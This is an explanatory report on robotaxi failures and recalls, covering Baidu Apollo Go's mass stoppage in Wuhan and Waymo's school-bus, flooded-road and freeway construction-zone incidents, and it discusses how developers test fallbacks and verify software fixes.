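A developer can shorten the queue by hiring more people or by reducing demand. Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and makes fewer robotaxis available if necessary. A developer could also limit how long a car waits for an answer. Waymo says its cars look for a place to pull over if they can't keep a stable connection, but the problem it described in the blackout was a long queue, and a car with a working connection could keep waiting.

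### The Wuhan stoppage

On the evening of 31 March 2026, Apollo Go robotaxis, run by the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped on roads across Wuhan. The failure seems to have started in the operator's own systems. The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* cites a traffic officer who said at least 100 cars had stopped. Police reported no injuries, but Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) mentions minor collisions and passengers stranded on an expressway.

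Some passengers couldn't get help. According to The Republic, one car's screen said staff would arrive within five minutes, but nobody came, and the passenger eventually got out alone. Another man spent nearly two hours in a car on the Third Ring Road while large trucks passed on both sides. City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers* reports that the in-car system repeatedly cut off his calls. Passengers could open the doors, but getting out in the middle of a fast road would have been dangerous.

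The police blamed a "system failure". According to a commentary in 凤凰网, *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a rule to stop where they were. That would explain why so many stopped together, but it isn't an official finding. In early September, FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported that Baidu had still not disclosed the cause or its fixes.

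China suspended new permits for autonomous driving after the outage, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). Apollo Go's service in Wuhan stayed shut for about four months. By 3 August, people could call its cars again in three districts, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). FintecDaily describes the restart as a limited trial confined to the outskirts. In one district, users could place an order but waited a long time without getting a car.

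A draft of China's mandatory safety standard would require a car to carry out a reasonable response with its own onboard system when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, according to the same 凤凰网 commentary. Aurora sets itself a similar requirement. An unanswered request should not affect a truck's safety, and the truck might pull off the freeway. A rule that let a car simply stop in its lane would not have helped the passenger on the Third Ring Road.

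### Testing the fallback before release

Developers can't test the unknown situation itself, but they can test what the car and its support staff do once something has gone wrong. The usual method is fault injection, in which engineers deliberately break part of the system. The failures above suggest these tests:

- Cut the data connection on a bridge, on a ramp and at an intersection, and check where the car comes to rest.
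- Keep the connection working but withhold the answer, to see whether the car ever stops waiting.
- Send wrong advice, including wrong facts as well as unsafe paths.
- Put a road closure just inside the edge of the permitted area.
- Feed the remote staff ten times their normal number of requests, and call the emergency hotline at the same time.
- Stop 100 simulated cars in the same few streets, and count how many block one another.

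A car should pass a test only if it stops in a suitable place and someone clears it within a set time. Waymo says it checks with every software release that its cars refuse unsafe path suggestions. The company has published much less about how it tests its staff under heavy workloads.

San Francisco wants regulators to require companies to write emergency plans and test them with city agencies, first in discussion exercises and then on the road if the city asks. Koopman similarly suggested mock disaster drills with city officials at Waymo's test sites, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). A drill could have revealed that a dispatcher might spend 53 minutes on one call, even though it can't reproduce a citywide power outage.

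### When the car never registers a problem

All of these responses depend on the car first detecting the hazard. Suppose a fleet meets 100 unfamiliar hazards, detects 90 of them and deals safely with 95 percent of those. It handles about 86 of the 100. Perfect remote assistance and stopping would raise that to 90, but in the other ten cases the car would still drive on as if nothing were wrong. *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*, in Roads & Bridges, reports that Waymos have entered flooded roads and also active construction lanes, in some cases because the software didn't recognise the construction zone.

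Information from outside the car's perception software can catch some of these errors. A city's flood warning could close a street on the map before the car arrives. Unexpected drag on the wheels could reveal water that the cameras had classified as wet asphalt, but only once the car was in it. Remote staff are unlikely to catch these errors because Waymo's assistants don't watch the cars continuously. If a car doesn't ask for help, probably nobody will be watching when it reaches the water.

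## Do fixes hold after a failure on the road?

When a driverless car fails in public service, its developer can restrict where and when the fleet drives, change the software, or both. In the United States, the developer may also have to file a recall with NHTSA, including a dated account of what went wrong. Waymo's filings and the regulators' documents cover three problems from the first known event to November 2026: passing stopped school buses, driving into flood water and entering closed freeway lanes. All three came back in some form after Waymo acted on them.

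### School buses

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta stopped at a school bus, then drove around the front of it and down its left side, close to students who were getting off. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes the incident, which the agency learned of from a media report. The agency opened an investigation on 17 October. It thought similar incidents had probably happened before, because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

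Waymo traced the behaviour to a software release of 20 August, according to its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo's cars already had a feature that keeps them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. The August release changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive off.

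Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October while investigating a rise in such events. The company sent out a correction between 5 and 17 November, outside its normal release schedule, and decided on 2 December to recall the software in 3,067 cars. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

Waymo believed its updated cars did better around school buses than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But Austin's school district told NHTSA about five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. These incidents are weak evidence against the fix, because some cars didn't receive it until 17 November.

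Later incidents are harder to dismiss. Austin had documented 19 by late November, when NHTSA's Tanya Topka emailed Waymo about them (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The total had reached 23 by late January (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). The district asked Waymo to stay off the roads while students were travelling to and from school, but School Bus Fleet reports that the company didn't pause its service.

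NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one of the January incidents, the case mentioned earlier in which a remote assistant gave a car wrong information. On 12 January, an empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It sent an assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and the assistant answered "No". The car then drove past the stopped bus, as did five other vehicles. Two days later another Waymo passed a bus on a special-needs route, and a third incident followed on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

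In November 2026, NHTSA closed its original investigation and opened a recall query, a review of whether a recall's remedy worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the query covers 2,895 cars and that most of the incidents happened after Waymo finished the update. Austin's figures don't fit that pattern, with 19 incidents by late November 2025 and only four more by late January 2026, so NHTSA is presumably also counting incidents from other places or from later in 2026.

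Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has had no citations since March. This is encouraging, but schools are closed for part of that period, and a car can pass a bus illegally without being cited. The August release also may not have been the only cause. Blad reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025. If any of them happened before late August, something else was already making the cars pass buses.

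### How engineers verify a fix

Engineers would normally check a correction like this in five steps:

1. They reproduce the event with the old software. If the old version doesn't fail in the simulator, the simulation is missing something, and a pass with the new version means nothing.
2. They vary the event. The bus can stand on the other side of the road, the car can arrive from a side street, or a truck can hide the stop arm for a few seconds.
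3. They run regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to check that the change hasn't broken something that used to work. For example, a car that has learned to wait for buses might now fail to clear the way for an ambulance.
4. They release the new version to part of the fleet first, so that a new fault affects fewer cars.
5. They monitor the fleet and compare how often the event happens before and after.

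In Waymo's August release, a change to prediction made an older feature misbehave, which is the kind of fault regression tests are meant to catch. A test that ended when the car had stopped for the bus would have missed the fault, because the car failed only when it set off again. The test has to continue until the bus retracts its stop arm.

Testing variations of an event on a closed course is slow. An official who lent Waymo a parking lot and seven school buses from different makers said the company brought two cars and tested for four hours. He said two or three more violations followed.

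A staged release can't prove much about a rare fault either. Blad quotes Waymo as saying that its cars safely handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week. If the number is 3,000, the fleet had about 22,000 encounters in the 51 days over which the 12 citations came, or one citation for every 1,800 or so. During the 13 days of the rollout, it would have had about 5,600 encounters, with perhaps half of them, or 2,800, in updated cars. Even if the update had changed nothing, those 2,800 encounters would have had roughly a one-in-five chance of producing no citations. Showing that the rate had fallen below one in 10,000 would take 30,000 encounters without a citation, or ten weeks.

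The public knows little about the tests Waymo ran. In the recall filing, the company says only that it released the correction after "successful validation". NHTSA asked for much more in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), including every relevant test and simulation, the measures and pass criteria, and the rules a car or a remote assistant uses to decide when the car may move past a stopped bus.

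### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The Miami Herald's *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* places the incident in San Antonio. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. The perception software had detected the hazard, so the error was in the decision to keep driving.

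Waymo restricted its service the same day. It used weather limits and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was likely. On 24 April, it decided to recall 3,791 cars. San Antonio's service was still suspended in May, according to Electrek (2026).

The restrictions were only an interim remedy. On 11 May, NHTSA noted in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) that Waymo had not supplied a final remedy, and told the company to amend its report. Waymo said it was working on additional software safeguards, Traffic Technology Today reports. The company doesn't appear to have published a final remedy since.

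Waymo's robotaxis continued to enter flooded streets, and in May the company paused service in Georgia and Texas because of it, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The recall covered only higher-speed roads, so some of these cars may have been on slower streets where the new limits didn't apply. In November, Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) listed flooding among the conditions that driverless cars had recently handled badly in California, but gave no details.

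So there is still no software fix for flooded roads that anyone could evaluate. Restrictions can protect people in the meantime, but a month without incidents wouldn't show that the car now stops for deep water. It may only mean that it didn't rain much or that the forecasts were good.

### Freeway construction zones

Waymo started carrying passengers on freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. In the account below, dates up to June come from the amended recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Later dates come from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and press accounts of Waymo's November filings.

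| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents in Phoenix, cars pass ramp-closure signs and enter planned construction zones. Waymo restricts freeway driving for a time |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the Bay Area drive between cones into closed lanes |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| 8 June | Waymo decides to recall the software in 3,871 cars |
| 16–29 June | Waymo updates the cars and starts returning to freeways on 25 June |
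| 1 October–6 November | Eight more incidents in closed lanes |
| 5 November | Three cars enter a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame |
| 6 November | A car tries to pass police vehicles that are slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Waymo narrows the conditions in which its cars may drive |
| 9 November | Three more cars enter closed lanes |
| 11 November | California bars driverless Waymos from its freeways, and Waymo suspends freeway rides nationwide |
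| 19 November | Waymo files a new recall covering 4,488 cars |

Press accounts date Waymo's return to freeways to July, probably because it was only starting in the last days of June. The eight autumn incidents presumably include those of 5 and 6 November, though the accounts aren't explicit about this.

In April, Waymo made an operational change, giving its cars better information about freeway closures. This made sense after cars had missed the signs for planned closures, but it didn't prevent the May incidents, in which cars drove between the cones. Elliot Slade, who was riding in a Waymo that entered a construction zone that month, told CBS News that the car sped up past the signs while police chased it.

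The June update went further by improving how the software recognises construction zones, giving them more priority over other freeway hazards and making the car slow down when it might be inside one. Waymo also improved the response to emergency vehicles in those zones and expanded what remote assistants could do there. This was a serious attempt at a general fix, but it didn't hold. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* reports that in the eight autumn incidents the cars failed to recognise lanes closed with cones, patrol vehicles or construction vehicles.

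The incident on Interstate 280 involved a traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back the traffic behind them. The Waymo tried to get past and briefly drove onto the shoulder before officers blocked the shoulder too, according to TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*. A human driver would recognise from the patrol cars' behaviour that nobody may pass, but software that treats them as slow vehicles would look for a way round.

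#### California's order

The DMV found that Waymo's driverless freeway driving posed "an imminent hazard to public safety". It said the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after corrective action for the May incidents. The order bars Waymo from driverless operation and testing on all the state's freeways until the company shows that it has corrected the problems. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the agency has given no timeline.

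The order applies only in California, but Waymo stopped offering freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin too. Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that the company is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. The Straits Times reports in *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* that Waymo said on 20 November that it was still working on the remedy for closed lanes.

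Waymo says the recent construction-zone encounters on US 101 "did not involve any injuries or collisions", and Potter quotes it as calling the episodes "largely isolated incidents". The lack of injuries and collisions is important, but it is limited evidence about the danger. All 11 incidents between 1 October and 9 November could have ended without a collision even if each had a one-in-five chance of causing one. It is also hard to accept that 11 incidents in 40 days were "largely isolated".

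Waymo's other recall of 19 November concerns the collision described earlier, at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. On 8 May, the car stopped as the officer had signalled, but crossing traffic then blocked its view of the officer. Newer accounts confirm that the software didn't retain the instruction to stop, so the car drove off and hit another vehicle.

### When one safety rule overrides another

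In the June filing, Waymo says its cars entered construction zones because the software was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", because it failed to recognise the zone, or both. Waymo doesn't name the other hazards. A simplified planner shows how the two causes can combine.

Suppose the planner gives each possible manoeuvre a penalty and picks the lowest. Entering a construction zone has a penalty of 100, which the planner multiplies by the probability *p* that the coned lane really is one. Staying in lane behind some debris has a penalty of 40. The car therefore changes lanes whenever

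100*p* < 40

or whenever *p* is below 0.4. If the software is only 30 percent sure that the cones mark a construction zone, entering the lane scores 30, and the car drives in. Each rule is reasonable on its own. The car avoids debris, and it avoids construction zones, but its doubt about the cones makes the first rule win.

Engineers can raise *p* by improving recognition, or raise the penalty. With a penalty of 200, the car in this example stays out, because 200 × 0.3 is 60. But suppose there is one stray cone beside the debris, and the software is 25 percent sure that the cone marks a construction zone. Moving over scores 25 with the old penalty, so the car goes around the debris. The new penalty raises that score to 50, so the car brakes behind the debris with traffic coming up fast. A test set of only construction zones would miss this new fault, so the regression tests also need stray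 cones.

The school-bus failure followed the same pattern, with the rule against holding up a bus overriding the rule to wait for it. The flood failure may have followed it too. That fault occurred on faster roads, where stopping is more dangerous, so the software may have put too much weight on the risk of a rear-end collision. This is only a guess from the wording of the recall, and Waymo hasn't said so.

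### Recalls as evidence

A recall filing gives dates and details that a company might not otherwise publish, but it is the company's own account. The entry for the cause of the defect is blank in all three filings, though Waymo explains part of the cause elsewhere in the school bus and construction zone filings. The number of recalled cars also includes cars with no reported failure. The flood recall covers all 3,791 cars that ran the software, but the filing describes only one car entering water.

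A recall doesn't mean that a problem has gone away, and its date isn't a reliable guide to when the cars were updated. Waymo had updated the whole fleet before it recalled the school-bus software, but it recalled the flood software before it had finished a remedy. NHTSA can later review whether a remedy worked, as it is now doing for the school-bus recall. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, had already concluded early in the year that the December recall had not fully fixed the problem.

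Recall counts are a poor way to compare developers, because one that files readily will look worse than one that corrects its software without filing. Waymo says it supports further discussion of how recall procedures should apply to software that changes over time, according to EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*. The company has an interest in the outcome, but its position is reasonable, because the recall form describes a defect and a remedy, and a driverless car's software may change again within weeks.

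### Why the failures came back

Waymo may have tested its fixes too narrowly. The April measures dealt with closures planned in advance, but the next failure involved cones. The school-bus update stopped the car from hurrying out of a bus's way, but in January a car passed a bus because a person gave it a wrong answer. Each fix seems to have addressed the cause of the previous incident without preventing the same outcome from other causes. A broader test would require the car to stay behind the stop arm whatever went wrong, including when a person gave it a wrong answer.

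Some of these scenes may also be hard to learn. Crews set up cones differently at each site, trucks and workers hide some of them, and a traffic break has no cones. The autumn incidents followed an update aimed at recognition and priority, which suggests that the June tests didn't include enough of this variety. School buses are a less convincing example because they have standard lights and stop arms, but a human assistant still got the answer wrong, and five other vehicles passed the same bus.

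Waymo's cars also drive more than they used to, so a fault that occurs at the same rate per mile causes more incidents. The fleet covered about two million miles a week in October 2025 and roughly four million in 2026. Freeway service spread to Miami in May and Austin in September. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that crashes involving Waymo cars tripled in Los Angeles last year as the company added cars, even though its crash rate per mile is falling.

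There were 13 freeway incidents in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. If the cars drove twice as many freeway miles per day in the autumn, the rate per mile fell by more than half. That would be a real improvement, but the problem would be far from fixed. The comparison is also rough because several cars often went wrong on the same day, perhaps at the same closure. If seven cars make the same mistake at one set of cones, it is more accurate to count that as one failure than as seven.

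More driving could explain why the number of incidents stayed high, but not why the cars still entered closed lanes after an update meant to prevent it. The freeway failures probably continued because the scenes vary a great deal and Waymo's tests covered too little of that variety. The school-bus fix seems to have partly worked. To be more certain, we would need to know how many closures and stopped buses the cars handled correctly before and after each update, and Waymo's recall filings don't include those numbers.
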